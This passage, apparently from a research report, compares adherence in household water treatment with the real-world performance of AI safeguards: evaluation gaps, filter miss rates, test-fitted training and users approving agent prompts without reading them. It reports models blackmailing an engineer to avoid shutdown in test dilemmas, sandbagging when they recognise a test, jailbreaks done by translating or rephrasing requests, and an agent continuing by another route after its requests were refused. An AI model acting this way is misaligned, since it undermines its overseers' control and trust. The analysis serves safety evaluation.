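| 0.001 | 290 | 258 | 137 | 11% |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 29 | 16 | 9% |

In the cleanest water, the loss is roughly proportional, so leaving 10% of the water untreated removes about 10% of the benefit. In the dirtiest water, it removes nearly all of the benefit, because the risk of infection levels off at high doses. At 0.1 rotaviruses per litre, for example, a person who drinks a litre of untreated water a day has a 5.2% chance of infection each day and is practically certain to be infected within a year. Treating 90% of the water cuts the daily chance to about 0.6%, but the yearly risk is still 88%, only 12% lower than without treatment. At 0.001 rotaviruses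 per litre, treating 90% of the water cuts the yearly risk from about 20% to about 2%, so the risk falls almost as much as the dose.

Device quality also matters more when people treat all their water. With one germ of each kind per litre and perfect adherence, the 6-log device averted 1,680 lost years, while a 2-log device averted only 347. At 90% adherence, they averted 69 and 65.

Bivins and colleagues, whose model has much the same structure, estimate that a drop from 100% to 90% adherence loses only about 30% of the protection in water with 1 to 10 germs per litre. This is hard to reconcile with their own formulas, which give a loss of well over half for each of the three germs at one germ per litre, and a larger loss in dirtier water. The true result of such a model is probably closer to Brown and Clasen's.

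### How far to trust the model

Brown and Clasen acknowledge that many inputs are uncertain. Most of the infection curves come from a few studies of healthy adults in richer countries, but the people most at risk are small children in poor countries. Nobody has good data on how many of these germs are in drinking water worldwide. The model also assumes people drink only two kinds of water, treated and untreated, although families may use several sources. The results depend heavily on rotavirus, which accounts for about 1,440 of the 1,680 years in the top row of the table. They note that rotavirus probably spreads more often by other routes than through drinking water.

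The yearly calculation also ignores repeat infections. It counts whether a person has at least one infection in a year, so a child with one and a child with five count the same. Field trials usually count episodes or days of illness. If every rotavirus infection in the example above were counted and immunity were ignored, treating 90% of the water would cut the yearly number from about 19 to about 2, which is nearly proportional. That count is also unrealistic, because immunity would prevent many of the 19 infections. But young children in the Bolivian trial had around four episodes of diarrhoea a year, and a treatment that prevented three of them would do a lot of good without changing the yearly figure. The steepest losses in the table are therefore probably too steep as predictions about diarrhoea.

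They would be more realistic in extremely dirty water, where even the daily risk levels off. In the example with 100 rotaviruses per litre, halving the dose cuts the daily chance of infection only from 75% to 70%.

The trials provide a rough test of the model. Brown and Clasen cite a review in which diarrhoea was 54% lower across 16 trials that reported adherence above 50% (relative risk 0.46, 0.25 to 0.84), and 25% lower across five trials that reported lower adherence (0.75, 0.63 to 0.90). The model correctly predicts that benefit rises with adherence, but it also predicts almost no benefit from treating only half of the water when the water is dirty, so the 25% reduction is far larger than expected. In Ethiopia, Mengistie and colleagues also found a larger benefit than the model predicts. Diarrhoea was 58% lower with chlorine in about 80% of samples, whereas in the model, with 0.1 germs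 per litre, 80% adherence gives only 6% of the benefit of perfect adherence.

Brown and Clasen suggest that biased reporting exaggerated the benefits in open trials. Such bias can't easily explain the fall in deaths that Kremer and colleagues estimate from trials in which many families used the treatment irregularly. Brown and Clasen also suggest that families treat their water more consistently when it looks or smells bad. If dirtier-looking water also contains more germs, even occasional treatment would remove a larger share of the germs than the share of water treated.

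A third explanation is that adherence means different things in the trials and the model. In the model, 80% adherence means that 80% of each person's drinking water is treated. In a trial, it usually means that fieldworkers found chlorine in 80% of homes. Suppose four households in five always treat their water and the fifth never does. With 0.1 germs per litre, four fifths of people get the full benefit, and the total is about 1,290 years averted. If every household instead treats 80% of its water, the total is 96. A one-day survey of homes can't distinguish between these two cases.

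Real use probably falls in between, as it did in Orissa. Brown and Clasen mention a filter trial that found no benefit. Household use was high, but 83% of adults and 95% of children also drank untreated water. Another trial of the same filter, in which few participants drank untreated water, found a large benefit.

The general lesson seems sound, although the exact percentages do not. Small lapses can matter a lot where the danger is high, and improving a good treatment does little for people who use it irregularly.

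### When germs pass from person to person

Brown and Clasen's model takes the germs in the source water as given. But those germs come from infected people, so a family that stays healthy also protects its neighbours. Brouwer, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Water, Sanitation, and Hygiene Interventions*, included this effect in a model of the WASH Benefits trial in Bangladesh, where chlorine alone achieved little despite high use. In their model, infected people release germs into three shared environments: water, hands and objects, and everything else, such as food and flies. Other people pick up the germs, fall ill, recover and can then be infected again.

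Brouwer and colleagues found many different combinations of values that matched 17,187 observations of whether a child in the trial had recently had diarrhoea. They then changed one factor at a time in each combination and recalculated the trial's result.

| Change to the water programme | Typical fall in diarrhoea among participants |
|---|---|
| None (the trial as it happened) | 8.1% |
| All participants use the chlorine | 11.6% |
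| Chlorine blocks twice as much transmission through water | 15.4% |
| The programme covers 20% of the community | 22.9% |

The share of the community taking part mattered most. The trial enrolled only family compounds with a pregnant woman, which held about 5% of the community by the model's middle estimate. The other 95% or so kept contaminating the shared surroundings. If more neighbours had joined, participants would have been exposed to fewer germs everywhere, including in places where chlorine has no effect.

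Better adherence increased the benefit by only 3.6 percentage points, but about 80% of participants were already using the chlorine, so there was little room for improvement. Still, increasing use by at most a quarter raised the benefit by more than two fifths. The calculation doesn't show how much protection would be lost if use fell to the 32% seen in Bolivia.

Chlorine's effect was limited because, by the middle estimates, only 23% of transmission went through water, and 52% went through routes that chlorine, latrines and handwashing do not affect. Brown and Clasen's model has no such limit because drinking water is its only source of infection. This is the main reason adherence looks so much more important in their model.

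All these estimates are rough. The trial results would have been similar if the chlorine worked poorly or if water played only a small role in spreading disease, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations. Brouwer and colleagues also could not tell which children in a compound lived in a household with chlorine, so they counted all of them as covered. This probably made the chlorine look less effective than it was.

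From an earlier version of this work, Brouwer (2023), in *Improving the effectiveness of water, sanitation, and hygiene interventions*, drew an order of priority for programmes. They should first block more of the routes of infection, then raise coverage, and only then improve efficacy and adherence. That order suits a trial with high adherence and low coverage, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Brouwer, Kraay and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic modeling approach to assessing the sensitivity of outcomes*, compare two imaginary programmes that each cut disease by half:

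- The first covers 11% of the community, and 75% of participants use it. Raising coverage to 22% would eliminate the disease, while perfect adherence would not.
- The second covers 75% of a community with much more disease, and only half of participants use it. Raising adherence to 92% would eliminate the disease, while full coverage would not.

In each case, the scarcer factor was the one worth raising. Where disease is very common, raising any single factor may not be enough. In *Where and how can WASH work?* (2024), Kraay, Brouwer and colleagues applied the model to the companion trial in Kenya, where about 27% of children in the control group had diarrhoea, compared with 6% in Bangladesh. Changing one factor at a time, including adherence, made little difference. Even if chlorine, latrines and handwashing had each worked perfectly against the transmission route it targeted, the combined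 programme would have cut diarrhoea by only about 24%. Cutting it by around half would have required 50% efficacy, perfect adherence and about 60% coverage together.

### A simple product

For harms that rise in proportion to exposure, a much simpler calculation is enough. A person who has the measure avoids a share 1 − R of the harm. If we write efficacy as E = 1 − 10^(−L), this share works out to A × E. People who don't have the measure avoid nothing, so for the whole population

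effectiveness = coverage × adherence × efficacy

Suppose 60% of households have water treatment tablets and use them on half of their water, and the tablets kill 99% of germs. The programme then removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.99, or 29.7%, of the exposure. Tablets that killed 99.9999% of germs would raise this only to 30.0%, because the reduction cannot exceed coverage times adherence (0.6 × 0.5).

If the measure blocks only one route to the harm, we also multiply by a fourth factor, the share of harm that comes by that route. Everyone in the Bangladeshi water group had the chlorine, so we can leave out coverage and multiply 80% adherence by the model's middle estimates of 44% efficacy and a 23% share of harm from water. The result is 8%, close to the 8.5% that the full model gives with its middle estimates.

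Multiplying a measure's efficacy by the share of time it is used underestimates protection when protecting one person also protects others. At 20% coverage, this calculation still gives 8% protection for each participant, while the transmission model gives about 23%.

Multiplying a measure's efficacy by the share of time it is used gives the wrong estimate when harm isn't proportional to exposure. If risk levels off at high doses, as it does for the dirtiest water Brown and Clasen considered, the estimate is too high. If only large doses cause harm, it is too low, because partial use may bring people below the dangerous level. Harm is also not proportional to exposure when an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

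Finally, the product assumes that people are as likely to use the measure on dangerous occasions as on safe ones. A family might treat its water four days in five but skip the days after heavy rain, which account for half of the germs in its water. Its adherence would be 80%, but it would avoid at most half of the exposure. A family that treats only cloudy water could have low adherence and still avoid most of the danger.

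The same arithmetic applies to an AI safeguard. Suppose AI coding agents issue 1,000 destructive commands a month, such as commands that delete the wrong database, and each does about the same damage. A checker catches 90% of such commands in tests. Its users account for 60% of the commands, and they leave it on for half of their work. It stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 270 commands a month, and the other 730 get through.

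The developer then improves the checker so that it catches 99%. On a benchmark, its miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that a safeguard lets through, falls from 10% to 1%. In use, the new version stops 297 commands and 703 get through, only 4% fewer than before. The old version would have stopped 378 if users had left it on for 70% of their work. If everyone had the checker and never switched it off, the upgrade would cut the number getting through from 100 to 10.

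## Do AI safeguards perform worse in deployment than in tests?

The calculation about destructive commands assumed that a checker that catches 90% of them in tests also catches 90% in use. It will often catch fewer. Even when a safeguard is switched on and nobody is trying to avoid it, it can do worse after release than it did in tests. It is hard to establish how much worse, because few researchers have measured the same safeguard in both settings. Some tests make a system look worse than it is.

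### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between an AI system's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in the real world. They give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to; for example, a model can use shortcuts to get multiple-choice questions right. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict what happens when many different people use the system. And no set of tests can cover every way a system can fail. Some models trained to refuse harmful requests complied when researchers merely rephrased the request in the past tense.

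They cite two studies in support of the second reason, but neither compares a system in tests with the same system in public use. In one, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Standard benchmarks can evidently miss a serious change in behaviour. However, the researchers found the errors through further tests, not by observing public use.

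The other study used test calls, although Bengio and colleagues say it found unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 6,234 American nurses and doctors assess over 307,000 calls with an AI agent that educates patients, follows up on their care and handles administration. Hippocratic AI makes the agent. In the company's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, its chief executive calls these "test calls" by clinicians it had hired, and counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) also places the exercise before real-world deployment.

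In the test calls, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest, in which 0.07% of advice could have caused minor harm and none raised concerns about severe harm. These calls cannot show that thorough testing before release can ensure safety in healthcare, although *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* presents the results as evidence that it can. Unlike a nurse playing a patient, many real patients don't know which symptoms matter or how to describe them.

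OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When OpenAI deployed a new model that can work alone for long periods to some of its own staff, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards. The account comes from the company itself and gives no failure rates.

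### Test cases unlike real ones

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a filter for dangerous actions by the company's coding agent missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic examples but 17% of 52 real ones. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for real actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

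A difference between a safeguard's miss rates in tests and in practice matters most when the safeguard is always on. Suppose the filter in the earlier example missed 5.7% of destructive commands in tests and 17% in practice. If everyone used it all the time, 170 of the 1,000 commands would get through instead of the expected 57. With 60% coverage and 50% adherence, the filter would check only 300 of the commands, so 751 would get through instead of 717.

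A model's measured safety depends on the test's format as well as its content. Developers often test a model by itself, with multiple-choice questions, and then release it inside software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Developers can't predict the size of the difference from a result in one format, so they can't correct for it by subtracting a standard margin from the benchmark score.

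In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) is concerned with harms that are missing from the test set. Gaikwad accepts the finding of several studies that automated red-teaming finds more weaknesses than human testers do, faster and at lower cost, but rejects the conclusion some people draw, that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Each benchmark covers a list of harms, attacks and settings fixed in advance. An automated attacker can search that list more thoroughly than a person can, but it cannot detect what is missing from it.

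Gaikwad finds the same pattern in older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics, but Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment or human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The tests in both fields were sound for what they covered, but the remaining problems were found by people who had a different background or were looking at a different population.

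Gaikwad tested whether AI tests have such a gap by machine-translating 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, answered the requests, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. None of the 75 answers to the English requests was judged unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) to the translated ones, including at least five in each language.

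Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it is not stronger evidence than that. It shows that a perfect score in English can coexist with failures in other languages. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so some of the failures may be errors by the translation software or the judging model. The statistical test also treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 prompts in five translations. The experiment added languages to the test but not new kinds of harm, so it supports only part of the argument.

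Developers can fix such failures as users report them, and Gaikwad agrees that this helps. In late 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into less common languages. The rate in the newer experiment was far lower, though the models and methods differ. But developers learn mostly about failures reported in a language and through a channel they follow. Incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harm to people in remote or marginalised communities.

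### Training that fits the test

When a developer finds a failure in a test, the easiest way to train it away is to use cases like those in the test. This can raise the score without improving behaviour much elsewhere.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. The team then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

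The problem looked almost solved on the test, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, also almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues regard this kind of training as risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

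Training data that was less similar to the test worked better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, but is not tempted itself and takes no action. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of the more similar data, and it also improved the audit results. Developers can therefore avoid fitting a model to the test, although a developer who looks only at the test score cannot distinguish the two kinds of training. The audits were also laboratory tests designed by the same company, so they are evidence of how the model behaves on unfamiliar tests, not in public use.

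A benchmark can also influence training by accident, because questions posted on the internet may end up in the training data of later models. One benchmark developer told Li, Tang and colleagues (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026) that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone. This developer gives each published dataset an estimated expiry date.

### Long conversations

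In August 2025, when OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, it admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. If people in distress tend to have the longest conversations, the safeguards are weakest for the users most at risk.

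Longer conversations would carry more risk even if a model stayed equally reliable throughout. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. A test with one reply per conversation would give a failure rate of 0.1%, but the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 200 is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. The degradation OpenAI described would increase this risk further, because the chance per reply also rises as the conversation goes on.

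The failure rate might rise for several reasons. A message that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after an earlier mention of self-harm, and the model has to connect the two. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. A model it trained specifically to remember them behaved as intended for longer.

Measurements of the effect are less clear than the admission. Gaikwad cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which models had up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn conversations in other languages than in single exchanges in English. That comparison changes both length and language, so it does not show how much of the increase comes from length.

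The problem is at least partly fixable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that helps the model notice warning signs that build up gradually, along with short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used simulated high-risk conversations. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (August 2026) still listed long conversations as a weakness that OpenAI was working on.

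### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading. In a test of behaviour, a model may follow its rules more strictly than it would with a real user. In a test of dangerous skills, it may perform below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is, and adding more questions that the model can recognise as a test would not fix this.

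Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the models could not recognize it from having read about it. Developers of newer models cannot rely on this precaution, because descriptions of well-known tests and of how models behaved in them are widespread online.

The same experiments suggest that an artificial test can also make a model look worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A model might behave better in an ordinary office than in an obviously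 fictional test, or worse if it behaved well because it recognised the test. The evidence that models can recognise tests is stronger than the evidence about how much this distorts any particular score.

### A trial with members of the public

The most careful comparison of laboratory and human results is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The trial shows that a correct answer from a model may not lead to a safe decision by its user, although it did not test a safeguard.

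Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups were each given a chatbot based on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two cases, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. This gave 600 responses per group.

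| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Another model playing the patient, with a chatbot's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot's help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Person using their usual sources | More often than with a chatbot | About as often as with a chatbot |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (1.45 to 2.13). The chatbots had high efficacy, at least at identifying conditions, but giving people access to them had no measurable benefit. Failure to use the chatbots cannot explain this, since everyone given one had to consult it at least once per case.

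Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot gave its advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole case. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and chatbot responses advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

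Users also often left the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers, because they were hardly better than chance at picking them out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Earlier studies that Bean and colleagues cite found something similar among professionals. Radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

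Tests without real users would not have predicted this result. The models usually passed when given medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while users' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Their scores only weakly predicted in which cases real people would choose the right action, and did not predict in which cases they would name the right conditions.

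The trial is limited because its participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, without the fear or urgency of a real one. Its data are also from August to October 2024, and today's models are much better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the missing information, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

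Newer models still often fail to ask for information they need. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested 11 models on conversations in which a patient reveals symptoms gradually. The models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have, even with instructions about the task. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department.

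Such results may be too pessimistic. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures largely to how the tests present the cases. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at a clinic talked to a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE before seeing their doctor, and the supervising physician never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Still, zero events in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved, and most people who ask a chatbot about symptoms have no physician supervising the conversation.

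### What benchmark developers say

Even some people who build safety benchmarks doubt their practical value. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five developers from universities and companies. The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any company had adopted it.

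The interviewees who worked in industry evaluated their own products with red-teaming, usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, and they kept changing their methods as problems appeared. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others lacked the time, the money or a reason to. One suspected that companies publish good scores mainly for public relations, and another worried that the scores create a false sense of safety.

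Building a benchmark usually requires several people to judge whether an answer is harmful, and even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm in mental health. Some interviewees saw this disagreement as a measurement problem to overcome with training and discussion. Others thought that safety means different things in different places and that a benchmark should represent the range of views. On the second view, a single pass mark can be wrong for many of the system's users.

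These opinions come from five people, found mainly through the researchers' own contacts, so they don't establish how common such views are. Li and colleagues also cite a larger body of similar criticism, including earlier interviews in which people who use benchmarks often considered them insufficient for real decisions. The researchers propose keeping public benchmarks but linking them to deployment, so that developers learn when a benchmark needs revision. They also ask companies to publish more about their internal tests, which outsiders can rarely examine.

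### The case for laboratory tests

Unlike field studies, laboratory tests can find a failure before it hurts anyone. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* that early detection also allows more thorough and cheaper fixes. For some harms, laboratory tests are the only acceptable option. It would be unethical, for example, to let suicidal people use the weaker of two chatbot versions in order to compare outcomes.

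They are also fast. Gaikwad's experiment ran on a personal computer in about two hours, so a critic could repeat it in another language in an afternoon. Bean and colleagues needed almost two months to collect their data, and had to replace 98 participants because the chatbots failed to respond. By the time such a trial has passed peer review, companies may have replaced the models it tested.

In a laboratory, a developer can run the same cases on two versions of a safeguard and see whether a change helped. In the field, the users, their requests and the surrounding software all change at once. Rare failures are also hard to find there. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 conversations, researchers would have to examine about 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, whereas in a laboratory they can concentrate on the dangerous cases. Anthropic could generate 1,000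 synthetic actions at will, but it had few real ones because it could add a case only after an agent attempted something dangerous during someone's work.

These advantages justify testing before release, but not treating the score as a forecast. Weidinger and colleagues also want monitoring after release, with the findings fed back into the tests. They give an example from medicine, where reports of devices that failed for patients of some races led to guidance on including a wider range of people in earlier trials. Similarly, after its staff found the unexpected behaviour in its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and it reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. The company still considers testing before deployment essential, but it now combines the tests with limited release and monitoring that can pause the model's work.

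## Why do users work around AI safeguards or stop paying attention to them?

An approval prompt protects people only if they read it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, which could interrupt users dozens of times a day. Anthropic then began switching most users to an automated check. Data from the months before the switch show how people treated the prompts.

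### How users responded to the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. Many people had also arranged to see fewer of them:

- 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.
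- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Few of these rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can do almost anything.

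Users could approve 97% of prompts even if they read every one, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If only one in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful user will approve 99%. Anthropic contrasts this approval rate with the one for plans, in which Claude Code describes how it will carry out a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, so they do push back when a question interests them. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so even someone who read everything would probably reject more plans than commands.

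Programmers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have been less careful than they reported, since people often overstate how well they follow safety advice, as families did in the Bolivian trial.

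### An experiment with a dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a custom-built environment and answered the agent's prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

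Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the check allowed, so 110 would have got past both. With people this inattentive, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. If it did not, some of the drop may be due to differences between testers, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

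With so many testers, chance is a minor concern (the 95% interval is roughly 12 to 16%), but the set-up raises larger doubts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file disappeared, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Someone whose own database is at stake is probably more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and the command was more obviously dangerous than many real ones. Anthropic makes the product and published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in a low score for people and a high one for the automated check.

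People did much better in an experiment with different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time. When they approved one, it was usually a harmless phone call to the airport, a small purchase, or another action that some users might welcome.

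Yan's participants had to answer only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third gave them a reason to refuse. They had no other work to finish. A programmer may face hundreds of technical prompts, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to meet a deadline. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. People can review an agent's actions reasonably well for a few minutes, but that is weak evidence of how well they would do it all day.

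### What share of dangerous commands do the prompts stop?

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts, and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the other sessions, the prompts stop 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%. This calculation makes five assumptions:

- Dangerous commands are spread evenly, so the sessions without prompts contain a quarter of them.
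- Users do not turn the prompts on or off during a session.
- When the prompts are on, every dangerous command triggers one. In reality, many users have rules that let some commands through.
- Users are as attentive on their own projects as the testers were in the experiment.
- A refusal prevents the harm. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

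The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Share of dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half of the dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts | 7% |
| Users' own rules let a third of the dangerous commands through in the other sessions | 7% |
| Users catch 5%, as the testers did after 50 prompts | 4% |
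| Users catch three times as many as the testers | 31% |
| Users catch 59.6%, as people did in Yan's experiment | 45% |

Inattention reduces protection more than bypassing the prompts does. If every session had prompts but users paid no more attention, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise only from 10% to 14%. If a quarter of sessions still skipped the prompts but users caught every dangerous command in the rest, it would rise to 75%.

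Users who approve without reading are not adhering to the safeguard, but this is hard to see in usage data because their clicks look the same as those of users who read first. The bottles that some Bolivian families put out only for show were similarly misleading because they looked like bottles in real use.

### Have experienced users found another way to supervise?

Users who bypass approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that many people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when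 something goes wrong.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, about 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52% said they check the result at the end, and half said they set limits beforehand, for example by ruling out certain folders. However, 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring, which one interviewee described as "just cross[ing] my fingers".

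Some users have clearly changed how they supervise the agent, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that they are as safe as before. Part of the rise would occur even if vigilance stayed the same, because users who have turned prompts off can no longer correct the agent by refusing a prompt and have to interrupt it instead. The comparison is also between groups of users, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

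Most of the time, users do not seem to interrupt agents because of danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the most common reason as supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). How often users intervene also depends on how well the agent works. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

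Interrupting an agent works well against a mistake that develops over several minutes, such as a misguided redesign of a program, and reviewing the result works for anything the user can undo. Neither helps much if the agent deletes the only copy of a database in under a second. For that kind of command, a user who has turned off the prompts needs protection set up beforehand, such as a backup or an isolated environment.

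### Why people stop reading

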